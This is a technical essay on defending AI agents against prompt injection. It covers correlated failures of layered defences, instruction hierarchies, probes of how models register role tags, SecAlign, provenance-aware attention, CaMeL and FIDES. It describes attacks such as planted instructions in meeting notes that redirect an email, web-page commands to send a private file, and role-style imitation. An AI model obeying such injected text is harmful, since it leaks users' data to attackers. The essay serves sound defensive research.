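A parameterised query never treats an attacker's text as code, so a firewall adds no protection against SQL injection there. The firewall matters at queries that developers forgot to parameterise. The two defences fail for different reasons, since a developer's oversight doesn't affect whether the firewall recognises an attack. But attackers don't choose queries at random, so multiplying the two failure rates would underestimate how many attacks succeed. If five of an application's 500 queries join strings, attackers will look for those five, where the firewall is the only check on their input. Parameterising those five queries would do more for security than improving the firewall.

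An agent that must read strangers' messages can't close all its gaps in this way. Because it only partly separates instructions from data, its filter has to catch attacks in text that the agent must read, as well as in text that a developer forgot to protect. These attacks are also harder to detect than SQL injection. SQL has a fixed grammar that rules can look for, and even so, many attacks passed some of the web application firewalls that Karakoc and Yilmaz tested. An instruction to a language model can take the form of any sentence. Agents therefore need filters more than web applications do, but there is less reason to expect those filters to work well. This strengthens the case for limiting what an agent can do after its filter misses an attack.

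## Redundant software and antivirus engines: do separate defences fail separately?

A second defence adds less if it tends to miss the same attacks as the first. Engineers have studied such shared failures since the 1980s, first in programs that separate teams wrote for the same job, and later in antivirus engines.

### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose two defences check every email, and the system blocks a message if either of them objects. An attack gets through only if both miss it. If the first defence misses a share p1 of attacks and the second misses a share p2, then:

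```
joint miss rate = p1·p2 + φ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))
```

φ (phi) is the correlation between the two defences' misses. It is zero if the misses are independent, positive if the defences tend to miss the same attacks, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if they fail independently. If φ is 0.4, the second term adds 3.6 percentage points and the joint miss rate is 4.6%. An attack that has passed the first layer then has a 46% chance of passing the second, instead of 10%.

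Correlation matters even more when the layers are good. Two independent layers that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss 0.01%. With φ at 0.4, they would miss about 0.41%, or about 40 times as many.

False alarm rates add instead of multiplying, because either layer can block a legitimate email. Two layers that each block 2% of legitimate emails will block about 4% between them, or slightly less if they sometimes flag the same email. In 100,000 emails that include 100 attacks, adding the second layer (with φ at 0.4) would stop five or six more attacks and block almost 2,000 more legitimate emails. The system could instead block an email only when both layers flag it, which would nearly eliminate false alarms. But an attack would then need to get past only one layer, and two independent layers with 10% miss rates would let through 19% of attacks.

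### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming, introduced in the late 1970s, uses redundancy to protect against software bugs. Several teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system takes the majority answer. This should make the system very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Earlier experiments had either taken independence for granted or not been designed to check it.

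Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that shared tests would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever a version crashed or any of its 241 results differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

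The individual versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. Knight and Leveson used each version's failure rate to calculate how many of the million inputs would make two or more versions fail if failures were independent. The calculation gave about 127, but the experiment produced 1,255. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed.

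Versions written at different universities still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine version failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. The Irvine version was right 99.9% of the time, but it would have been useless as a backup for the Virginia version.

Some of these failures happened because more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is 0. This oversight caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Four programmers made the same wrong assumption about comparing angles, but that mistake made versions fail together on only eight inputs.

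The experiment tested versions of one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to others. They claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than independence would predict, not that it doesn't work. Some of its proponents objected anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what the study had done. The method is attracting interest again because language models have made extra versions cheap to write, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

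### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

The figure of 127 assumes that each version is equally likely to fail on every input, but in practice some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee modelled this variation mathematically, and Littlewood and Miller extended their model. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) summarises both models and applies them to intrusion detection systems.

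Suppose two layers face 1,000 attacks, 900 ordinary and 100 hard. Each layer misses 4% of the ordinary attacks and 64% of the hard ones, so each misses 10% overall. If one layer's result on a given attack has no effect on the other's, both layers will miss one or two of the ordinary attacks and about 41 of the hard ones. The joint miss rate is therefore 4.2%, whereas multiplying their overall miss rates gives 1%. This correlation comes entirely from the variation in difficulty, without any copied work or shared coding mistakes.

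In the Eckhardt and Lee model, any given input is as hard for one layer as for the other. The joint miss rate is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the difficulty across inputs. A variance can't be negative, so the joint miss rate is never lower than it would be if the layers failed independently, and it equals that rate only if all inputs are equally hard.

Littlewood and Miller allowed each layer to have its own hard inputs, as it might if the designers used different methods. The joint miss rate then becomes:

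```
joint miss rate = (A's average)·(B's average) + covariance of A's and B's difficulty
```

This is the earlier formula with the φ term replaced by the covariance, which can be negative. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 attacks are hard for layer A only, another 100 are hard for layer B only, and the other 800 are ordinary. Each layer still misses 10% overall, but together they miss only about six attacks in 1,000, fewer than the ten expected if they failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini report that experiments combining different ways of finding software faults have achieved better-than-independent results.

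So it isn't enough for two defences to come from different teams. They also need to have trouble with different attacks.

### Antivirus engines in pairs and larger sets

Antivirus engines are more like prompt injection defences than missile software is, because their inputs come from attackers. For *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (2009), Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues collected 1,599 malware samples between February and August 2008, using decoy computers that attackers tried to infect. Every day for at least 30 days, they sent each sample to VirusTotal, a service that ran files through engines from 32 vendors.

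Half the engines missed fewer than 1% of these checks, while six missed more than 10%. The best engine missed 0.027%. When a detection by either engine in a pair counted as a success, 163 of the 496 possible pairs beat the best single engine, and 91 missed nothing.

The gain varied a lot between pairs. Of the 15 pairs formed from the six weakest engines, 14 still missed more than 10%. Some pairs did no better than their stronger engine alone, because the weaker engine missed everything the stronger one missed. The Virginia and Irvine programs had shown the same pattern.

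*Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) tested larger sets of engines on the same samples, leaving out the six weakest engines to avoid exaggerating the benefit. *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (Cukier, Gashi and colleagues, 2013) repeated the work with newer samples and again left out the engines that missed more than 10%.

| | 2008 samples | 2012 samples |
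|---|---|---|
| Malware samples | 1,599 | 922 |
| Engines tested, and kept for combinations | 32, 26 | 42, 35 |
| Checks missed by the best single engine | 0.027% | 0.005% |
| Single engines that missed nothing | None | None |
| Pairs that missed nothing | 25% | Under 12% |
| Sets of three that missed nothing | 52% | Under 24% |
| Set size at which every combination missed nothing | 15 | 32 |

Combining engines helped in both years, but by different amounts. Any set of 15 engines would have caught every sample from 2008. In 2012, as many as 31 engines missed the same sample on the same day, so a rule based on the 2008 results for how many engines to buy would have been out of date within four years.

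The share of perfect pairs also overstates the benefit. The best engine in 2008 missed only one of the 1,599 samples at any point, so a partner only had to catch that sample on the right days to make the pair perfect. The fall in the average miss rate is a better measure. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues analysed the 2008 samples further in *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* (2012) and found that pairs drawn from the 26 engines missed about a tenth as much, on average, as single engines. The miss rates they report for single engines imply that pairing would have cut the average more than twentyfold if the engines had failed independently. Pairing therefore reduced misses by a large factor, but at most about half the factor that independence would have given.

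The difficulty account fits these results. For the ten best engines, at least three-quarters of the samples were never missed, but the hardest sample was missed in at least half the checks. Choosing better engines lowered the average miss rate, but some samples were still hard for most engines to detect.

The numbers have three limitations. Of the 1,599 samples, 1,054 appeared only once, and these fell into just 81 families, so many samples were probably altered copies of the same malware. VirusTotal also passed poorly detected samples on to the vendors, so the test may have improved the engines. It ran only the part of each product that looks for known signatures, which left out any checks on how a program behaves.

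Most importantly, none of the studies included harmless files, so an engine that flagged every file would have had a perfect score. Bishop and colleagues could only show how much detection would fall if engines had to agree, as a guard against false alarms. With the 2008 samples, 52% of sets of three engines caught everything if one alarm was enough, but only 4.6% did if two of the three had to agree.

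### An attacker who looks for the overlap

The tests of the missile programs used random inputs, and the antivirus tests used malware that was spreading at the time. But adaptive attackers choose their inputs, so some security engineers doubt that redundancy helps much against them. They reason that someone who can defeat one copy of a defence can presumably defeat two.

Littlewood and Strigini think whether redundant copies fail separately depends on what they share. Their example is the set of 13 root servers that support the internet's directory of domain names. If each server has its own strong password, breaking into all of them takes 13 times as much work as breaking into one. If they all run software with the same hidden flaw, it takes little more work than breaking into one. Redundancy can even make things worse if an attacker can use one corrupted server to subvert the rest.

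They also point out that attackers control the mix of attacks, so an average over past attacks may not predict future ones. In the example with 100 hard attacks in 1,000, 4.2% got past both layers. If attackers learn which attacks are hard and send only those, 41% will get past both, even though neither layer has become worse. In the example where each layer had its own hard attacks, sending only one layer's hard attacks would get just 2.6% past both.

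For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack. If one layer misses 64% of a given type and the other misses 4%, the pair can't miss more than 4% of that type, even if the first layer misses everything the second does. This limit holds only while new attacks resemble the ones in the test. An adaptive attacker can revise an attack within a type until it passes both layers, then reuse it until somebody fixes the gap.

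A second layer can be useful even if it is not independent of the first. A joint miss rate of 4.6% is still less than half of a single layer's 10%. Littlewood and Strigini note that multi-version programs were much more reliable on average than single versions, despite strongly correlated failures. The advantage is smaller and harder to predict against an adaptive attacker, but the attacker still has to find an input that passes both checks, which usually takes more work than passing one. A second layer adds only false alarms if it misses everything that the first one misses.

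### Different mechanisms and measured overlap

Two antivirus engines that look for signatures are both content-based defences and work in much the same way. An identity-based rule in ordinary code and an injection classifier have less in common, since rewording a command can fool only the classifier. Their failures will therefore probably overlap less than those of two classifiers.

Some attacks, though, get past both defences, as the false account number from Hartley's real mailbox does. If such attacks make up 1% of a test set, the pair will look excellent, but an attacker who sends only these will succeed every time.

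A classifier and an intent check also work differently, but developers may use language models for both. If both models read the attacker's email, the same wording could mislead them. The missile programs had a shared weakness even though they came from separate universities.

Testers therefore have to measure how often both layers miss the same attack. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, experiments can't establish independence and nobody is entitled to assume it. Defences that miss several attacks in a hundred are easier to study, because their failures are common enough to count. A tester can run both layers on the same attacks, record each layer's result, and compare the rate of joint misses with the product of the separate miss rates, as researchers have done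 for language-model defences in 2026. The tester should make this comparison separately for each type of attack and include attacks revised to get past both layers at once. Both layers should also be tested on ordinary mail, because the antivirus studies could not show how many legitimate messages a second layer would block.

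## Role labels inside a language model

Rewording a command can get it past an injection classifier but not past an identity-based rule in ordinary code. Many AI systems, however, rely on the language model itself to treat sources differently. Developers label each piece of text with its source and train the model to give some sources priority over others. If the model identifies the source partly by how the text is written, rewording can get a command past this defence too, and adding a classifier will then help less than expected.

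### What a role tag does

Early users of language models typed "User:" before a question and "Assistant:" after it so that the model would answer the question instead of continuing it. Ye and colleagues recount how these typed labels were later replaced by formal tags, which the program around the model inserts. Developers then came to rely on this formatting aid for security.

The tags protect a system only if the program assigns them correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) calls correct labelling a security requirement, because models learn to give more weight to text under a privileged tag. If a developer's program copied a stranger's email into the system prompt, the model would receive it with the developer's authority.

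Role tags are also coarse. Current methods rank a few roles and fix them during training, according to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026). When the office manager's assistant opens an email from her director and another from a stranger, both are tagged as tool output, so the tag can't show that one sender deserves more trust.

### Training a model to rank its sources

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this ranking of system, user and tool text as the instruction hierarchy. They trained GPT-3.5 to follow it, using invented examples in which the levels conflict. OpenAI has since added a role for application developers, ranked between the system and the user. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) notes that GPT-5's system card describes such a chain of command, but that recent tests of commercial models have found the ranking brittle.

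Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define OpenAI's current ranking as a step-by-step procedure. It starts with B0, the set of all possible responses, and goes through the roles from highest to lowest. If Ci is the set of responses that the instructions from role i allow, then:

```
Bi = Bi−1 ∩ Ci    if at least one response is in both sets
Bi = Bi−1         otherwise
```

An instruction therefore counts only if the model can follow it without breaking a higher-ranking one. Suppose the developer has forbidden the assistant to send bank details outside the company. If a stranger's email asks for them, the assistant should ignore the request because it conflicts with that rule. But if the email asks for a copy of last week's meeting notes, the request conflicts with neither the developer's rule nor the manager's request about the Hartley invoice, so the procedure, read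 literally, would have the assistant comply. A ranking that only settles conflicts is not enough to stop injections, so the developer also has to establish that nothing in tool output counts as a command.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks in which a higher-ranking message set a rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a lower-ranking message was designed to make the model break it. A second model wrote the lower-ranking messages, tested them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them. Ordinary code checked whether each response followed the rule, and the training rewarded those that did.

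Some tasks only looked like conflicts. In one, the higher-ranking message gave a password and said it was not confidential, so the model had no reason to withhold it. Without such tasks, the model could learn to refuse whenever a password came up, based on the content of a message instead of its source. The model's average helpfulness score on safety tests was 0.77 when the researchers included these tasks and 0.61 when they left them out.

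After the training, the model followed the higher-ranking instruction in an average of 94.1% of cases across 16 tests, up from 84.1%. On an internal OpenAI set of injections designed to make an agent send malicious emails or do other harm, it resisted 100%, up from 44%. The gain was much smaller on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, where the score rose from 88% to 91%. The model also did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

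A perfect score on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of how a model will fare against attackers who adapt. Guo and colleagues therefore paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts, with a bonus for success. The participants succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one, even though they made more attempts against the retrained model (an average of 52 per task, compared with 33). The tasks involved simple rules like the one about the PIN, so the 11.7% is not an estimate of how often an email assistant would fail.

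### Marking and separating untrusted text

A role tag marks only the start and end of a text, which may be thousands of words apart in a long email. Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, marks the source throughout the untrusted text. It requires no retraining, but the model still has to interpret the marking and act on it.

Two other methods, StruQ and SecAlign, change how the model is trained. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate parts of a structured input and trains the model to follow instructions only from the first part. SecAlign gives the model an input that contains an injection and trains it to prefer a response that does the user's task over one that obeys the injection.

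*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) compares SecAlign with several ways of marking or warning about untrusted text, using Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One test set, SEP, hides a checkable instruction in harmless text on many subjects. PI-Attack and DataSentinel use classification tasks such as spotting spam, and Math-Tutor uses maths problems. The table shows attack success rates.

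| Defence | SEP | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 21.3% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| Written reminder to ignore embedded commands | 30.9% | 16.1% | 20.7% | 19.9% |
| Delimiters around untrusted text | 11.7% | 9.0% | 22.4% | 4.1% |
| Unpredictable markers around untrusted text | 15.8% | 2.1% | 12.1% | 26.6% |
| SecAlign | 2.0% | 0.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% |

The markers helped on some sets and hardly at all on others, and the unpredictable ones did worse than no defence on the maths problems. SecAlign was much more consistent. Its weakest result was on DataSentinel, which has only 178 examples, so a few failures could account for it. Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison to show the advantages of their own design, and Llama-3-8B is small by current standards. They did not test StruQ, but they argue that it has the same weakness as markers, because nothing forces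 the model to follow the boundary.

### Measuring how a model registers a source

A model can ignore a command in an email because the email is tool output, or because the command looks like an attack. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so Ye and colleagues examined the models' internal states. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which changes from one layer to the next. A probe is a simple classifier that reads those numbers, here to estimate which role the text belongs to.

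In real conversations, text with user tags also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on it could learn to recognise the style instead of the tag. For each model, Ye and colleagues therefore placed 250 passages of ordinary web text under each of five tags: system, user, the model's reasoning, its answer, and tool output. Since the words were identical under every tag, the probe could learn only the difference that the tag made. They left the tag tokens out of the probe's training data, so it had to find that difference in the text that followed.

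They then applied the probes to 200 real conversations in each of four open models. With the correct tags, the probes gave user-written text an average probability of 84–99.7% of being user text, depending on the model. When the researchers put the same conversations under the tool tag, this probability fell by only 3 to 12 percentage points, to 76–88%. It should have dropped to almost zero if the tag had determined the role.

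The label does have an effect when nothing competes with it, since the probes identified the tags accurately on new passages of neutral web text. But in the one model where Ye and colleagues examined the effect of position, text registered less as system text the further it was from the start of the input, even when they inserted extra system tags. This may explain why long system prompts lose their priority.

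A probe can't prove that the model has no other record of the label. The numbers it reads might respond to both label and style, while the model tracks the label separately elsewhere. The case is stronger because the probe results match how the models behaved. In one experiment, researchers sent harmful requests in user messages, together with text that imitated the style of a more trusted role. The attack succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% of the time when they rewrote the text to keep its argument and remove the imitated style. The label was the same in both versions, so style accounted for most of the difference.

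In another experiment, closer to the email assistant's situation, an agent had to summarise web pages containing a command to send a private file to an outsider. The command was the same in all 1,000 attempts, but the text around it varied, which changed how strongly the command registered as the user's. The agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group of attempts where the command registered least strongly as the user's, and 70% of the time in the group where it registered most strongly. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for the role that the surrounding text named as its source.

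The probes covered four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may work differently. The behavioural tests did include commercial models, among them the GPT-5 family from 2025. Ye and colleagues expect further training to teach models to resist this particular imitation, but they don't think that would fix the underlying weakness.

### Recognising the source or recognising the attack

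Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways for a model to resist an injection. A model using role perception recognises a web page as tool output and therefore ignores any command in it, however unusual the wording. A model using attack memorisation refuses because the command resembles attacks from its training. They conclude that current models rely on memorisation, which would explain why models with near-perfect benchmark scores still fail against people who keep revising their attacks.

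A model might also reject a command because it is unrelated to the user's request, as an intent check would. This could work against an unfamiliar attack, but it would still depend on what the command says. The tool tag shifted the probes' results slightly, so a model may combine several of these methods. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the label often fails to override the wording.

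In *IH-Challenge*, GPT-5-Mini resisted attacks that were not in its training, which might mean that it had become better at tracking sources or that it had learned to recognise a broader range of suspicious wording. Ye and colleagues suggest using role probes to find out whether a defence changes how a model represents sources or only teaches it to recognise more patterns.

According to the earlier table of five attacks, an identity-based defence stops an open command "however the attacker words it". That holds for a rule in code, but it isn't a safe prediction for a role label that a model has to interpret. A defence that relies on such a label is identity-based by design, but it may work largely by judging content. If the model and a classifier both learned from similar collections of known attacks, a new kind of attack could get past both. Their misses would then be correlated, like those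 of the missile programs whose programmers made similar mistakes.

The overlap may still be smaller than this suggests. The model may mistake an injected command for the user's words only if the command sounds like a request, and an injection classifier looks for requests inside an email. The wording that misleads the model could therefore make the classifier more likely to flag the command.

Guo and colleagues tested a second check by having GPT-5-Mini, after its new training, also act as a monitor that judged whether each response respected the hierarchy. The monitor reduced the human attackers' success rate from 11.7% to 7.1%, or from about 31 successful tasks to 19. Each group had fewer than 270 tasks, so chance may account for part of the difference. In a separate test on fixed attacks, the monitor and similar additions generally gave the retrained model little extra protection relative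 to the capability it lost, and some made it less robust. The additions may have missed the same attacks as the model, or the model may have left them few attacks to catch.

A mismatch between a text's role label and its wording could signal an injection. Ye and colleagues ask whether a system could detect injections by comparing the role the program assigned with the role a probe reads from the model. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* tried a related idea, measuring how strongly untrusted text registered as system text in two models. Its scores for telling attacks from harmless text ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector with these scores could inform a decision but would be too unreliable to use alone.

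### Building the source into the network

Ye and colleagues studied models that receive role labels as tags in the text. Some researchers instead alter the network so that each token's source affects how the network processes it. This might prevent the text's wording from overriding the label, depending on how the network uses that information.

The simplest version adds a set of learned numbers to each token according to its role. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that this mainly changed how readily a model refused requests, with less effect on how accurately it resolved conflicts between instructions. Adding role labels therefore did not necessarily teach the model to rank the roles.

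*ASIDE* (2025) makes a larger change. The company that runs the model marks each piece of text as instruction or data, and the network rotates the numbers that represent data tokens by 90 degrees. The same word is therefore represented by different numbers in an email than in a request. Of eight angles tested on the model Qwen3-8B, 90 degrees separated instructions from data best, scoring 71.4%, which is still well short of complete separation.

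Zhang and colleagues' design, the provenance-aware transformer, also limits how much untrusted text can affect the rest of the network. The program assigns every token to one of four sources: the system prompt, the model's own output, the user and other trusted content, or untrusted content. As in any language model of this type, the network computes a score for each pair of tokens i and j, which sets how much the earlier token j contributes to the processing of token i. The new design adds a second term:

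```
score(i, j) = (qi · kj)/√d + B(source of i, source of j)
```

The first term is the usual one and depends on the tokens' content (qi and kj are lists of numbers computed from the two tokens, and d is the length of each list). The second term, B, depends only on the tokens' sources. It starts at zero for most pairs, but at a large negative number, −δ, when token i is the model's own output or the user's text and token j is untrusted. The network exponentiates the scores to turn them into weights, so adding −δ multiplies the untrusted token's weight, before rescaling, by e^−δ. If δ were 10, that weight would fall by a factor of about 22,000. Attackers can choose words that raise the first term, but they can't change the second, because the program assigns the sources.

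Zhang and colleagues added this mechanism to four open models with up to 8 billion parameters. For comparison, they also trained each model on the same injection examples without the mechanism. On SEP, which resembled the training data, both versions had attack success rates below 1%. On the three less familiar sets, the altered models' rates stayed at or below 0.05%, while the ordinary models' rates varied widely. On PI-Attack, for example, the rate for Mistral-7B was 17.77% with ordinary training and 0.03% with the mechanism. This is what one would expect if the ordinary models had learned to recognise attacks and the altered ones were responding to the source of the text.

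The researchers then switched off the source term in the trained networks. Attack success rose to between 8% and 98%, depending on the model and test set. In many cases the models did worse than they had before any training against injections. The protection therefore came mostly from the source term, and the networks had learned little about resisting attacks without it.

Zhang and colleagues also gave simulated attackers full access to the Llama version, including its internal numbers. Two automated methods for optimising attack text succeeded 1.44% and 1.56% of the time, although the paper's text gives 0.87% for the second. Without any defence, both had succeeded in about half of attempts. Ordinary training alone reduced these rates to 3.19% and 19.69%, so the altered network was harder to fool by changing the words. The test did not include human attackers, and nobody has yet shown that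 the method works in the much larger models behind commercial agents.

The bigger difficulty is that an agent often needs untrusted text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network suppresses everything labelled untrusted, including legitimate data. Their training examples avoided this problem by labelling only the injected instruction as untrusted and the rest of the document as trusted, so the labels marked which words to ignore. A mail program couldn't supply such labels, because it can detect that an email came from outside the company but not which sentence is malicious.

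Suppose the office manager's assistant used this network to find the Hartley invoice. If the program labelled Hartley's email untrusted, the network would largely ignore the invoice along with any injection. If the program labelled the email trusted, the network would apply no penalty to an injection in it. The main test of the network's usefulness didn't address this problem, because it used general requests instead of tasks that depend on untrusted documents. On that test, the altered Llama and Qwen models did about as well as the originals or better, while the altered Mistral model did somewhat worse.

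CaMeL approaches this problem with code outside the model. Zhang and colleagues propose keeping the separation inside the network. The network would suppress sources of mixed trust only moderately, and a content-based detector would flag the passages that need stricter treatment. They have not tested this combination. The network would have to let through enough text from the emails for the assistant to use them, and the more it let through, the more the manager's safety would depend on the detector.

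## CaMeL: keeping untrusted text away from an agent's decisions

An agent has to read untrusted text, but CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, uses one language model to read that text and another to decide what to do. Ordinary code sits between the two models and records where each value came from, so an attacker can't alter that record by rewording an email.

### Two models and a controller

CaMeL builds on a design from Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which uses two large language models (LLMs). A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, an ordinary program, runs the tools and stores their results as variables.

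Suppose the office manager asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model issues a command to fetch the email. The controller runs the command, stores the email as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then issues a command to summarise $VAR1, so the controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. Finally, the privileged model issues a command for the controller to show $VAR2 to the manager. An injection in the email could spoil the summary, but it could not reach the model that can send mail.

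Willison allowed one exception, for cases where the quarantined model only chooses from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it on. He still called his solution "pretty bad", because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

### Sending Bob a document

The CaMeL paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), identified a further weakness, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name.

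CaMeL's privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted version of the Python language, roughly like this:

```
notes    = find_recent_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
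```

The program is complete before either model sees the notes. Like a parameterised query, it has a fixed structure with slots for the values.

CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension of CaMeL, one kind of tag records a value's sources and the other lists who may read it. Suppose an attacker has edited the meeting notes so that they instruct any model reading them to give a different address for Bob.

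1. The interpreter fetches the notes and tags them as untrusted.
2. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns the correct document name.
3. The quarantined model obeys the planted instruction and returns the attacker's address. The interpreter tags the address as coming from the notes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents, applies the same rule, so an address that a quarantined model extracts from an untrusted email remains untrusted.
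4. The interpreter fetches the document, along with the list of people who may read it.
5. Before it sends the email, the interpreter runs the policy for that tool. The policy is a Python function that looks at the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

Under the original dual-LLM pattern, the attacker would have received the document. With CaMeL, the result depends on the policy. In Willison's account, the policy lets the assistant email trusted addresses without asking but requires the user's approval for any others. The attacker's address would require approval, but so would Bob's real address if it wasn't already on the trusted list. The user would have to notice which one was wrong.

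A better policy could use the list of permitted readers. It would allow the email if Bob already had permission to read the document, and block the document from being sent to the attacker. If the planted instruction had changed the document's name instead, this policy would prevent Bob from receiving a file he wasn't allowed to see, but he could still receive the wrong file from among those he was allowed to see.

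CaMeL is an identity-based defence because its policies depend on the tags. Even if an attacker completely fools the quarantined model, the program still calls the same tools in the same order.

### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 attack scenarios in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office systems. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), the agent in the CaMeL paper completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. With CaMeL, no attack within the paper's threat model succeeded, but the agent used almost three times as many tokens. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67%, probably from an earlier version of the CaMeL paper.

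*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reran CaMeL with two other models and also tested it on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks.

| Test | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 79% | 53% | 40% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 73% | 48% | 17% | 0% |
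| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 53% | 0% | 39% | 0% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 0% | 52% | 0% |

CaMeL had perfect security in every test, but this means little on AgentDyn, where it completed no tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that its restrictions on data were too strict for open-ended work. On AgentDojo, CaMeL took 49 seconds per task, compared with 5 seconds for the undefended agent. Wang and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own defence, so they had less reason to make it perform well. The choice of model may also matter, since the CaMeL paper's 77% came from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model.

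### Microsoft's FIDES

Microsoft researchers built a related system, FIDES, using information-flow control, a security method that dates from the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result gets the stricter labels:

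```
integrity of the result = untrusted if x or y is untrusted
readers of the result   = readers of x ∩ readers of y
```

If the manager and accounts may read an invoice, and the manager and her director may read a contract, only the manager may read a summary that draws on both.

Code checks these labels before each tool call. One policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if both the decision to act and the details of the action are trusted. Another allows the agent to send data only to people who are allowed to read it. The second policy limits what an attacker can obtain, though an injection can still influence the agent.

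CaMeL's privileged model writes a program in advance, whereas the FIDES planner chooses one step at a time. The FIDES planner receives trusted results directly, while the system hides untrusted ones in variables. The planner can open a variable, but its later decisions then count as untrusted and the first policy blocks any consequential action. To avoid this, the planner can ask a quarantined model a yes-or-no question about the hidden text. A policy may allow the planner to act on the answer, since the attacker can influence only one bit of information. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it.

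Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either. This count excludes three successes that the benchmark recorded against FIDES, which the researchers ruled out after examining them by hand. One of their reasons was that the attack had changed a text without changing the agent's actions, so a count of zero does not cover every way an injection can mislead a user.

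The checks alone were therefore enough to stop the attacks. In these results with GPT-4o, FIDES's advantage was that it completed more tasks under those checks.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging (Slack) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

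FIDES completed about 50% of tasks on average across the four settings, while the unprotected agent completed 84%. A better model narrowed the gap, and FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, up from 41% with GPT-4o, because o1 handled the variables more reliably. Wang and colleagues report a completion rate of only about 25% for FIDES, which conflicts with these figures.

FIDES also had unusually good labels in this experiment. AgentDojo does not label its data as trusted or untrusted, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company would have to label its data without knowing where an attack would come from.

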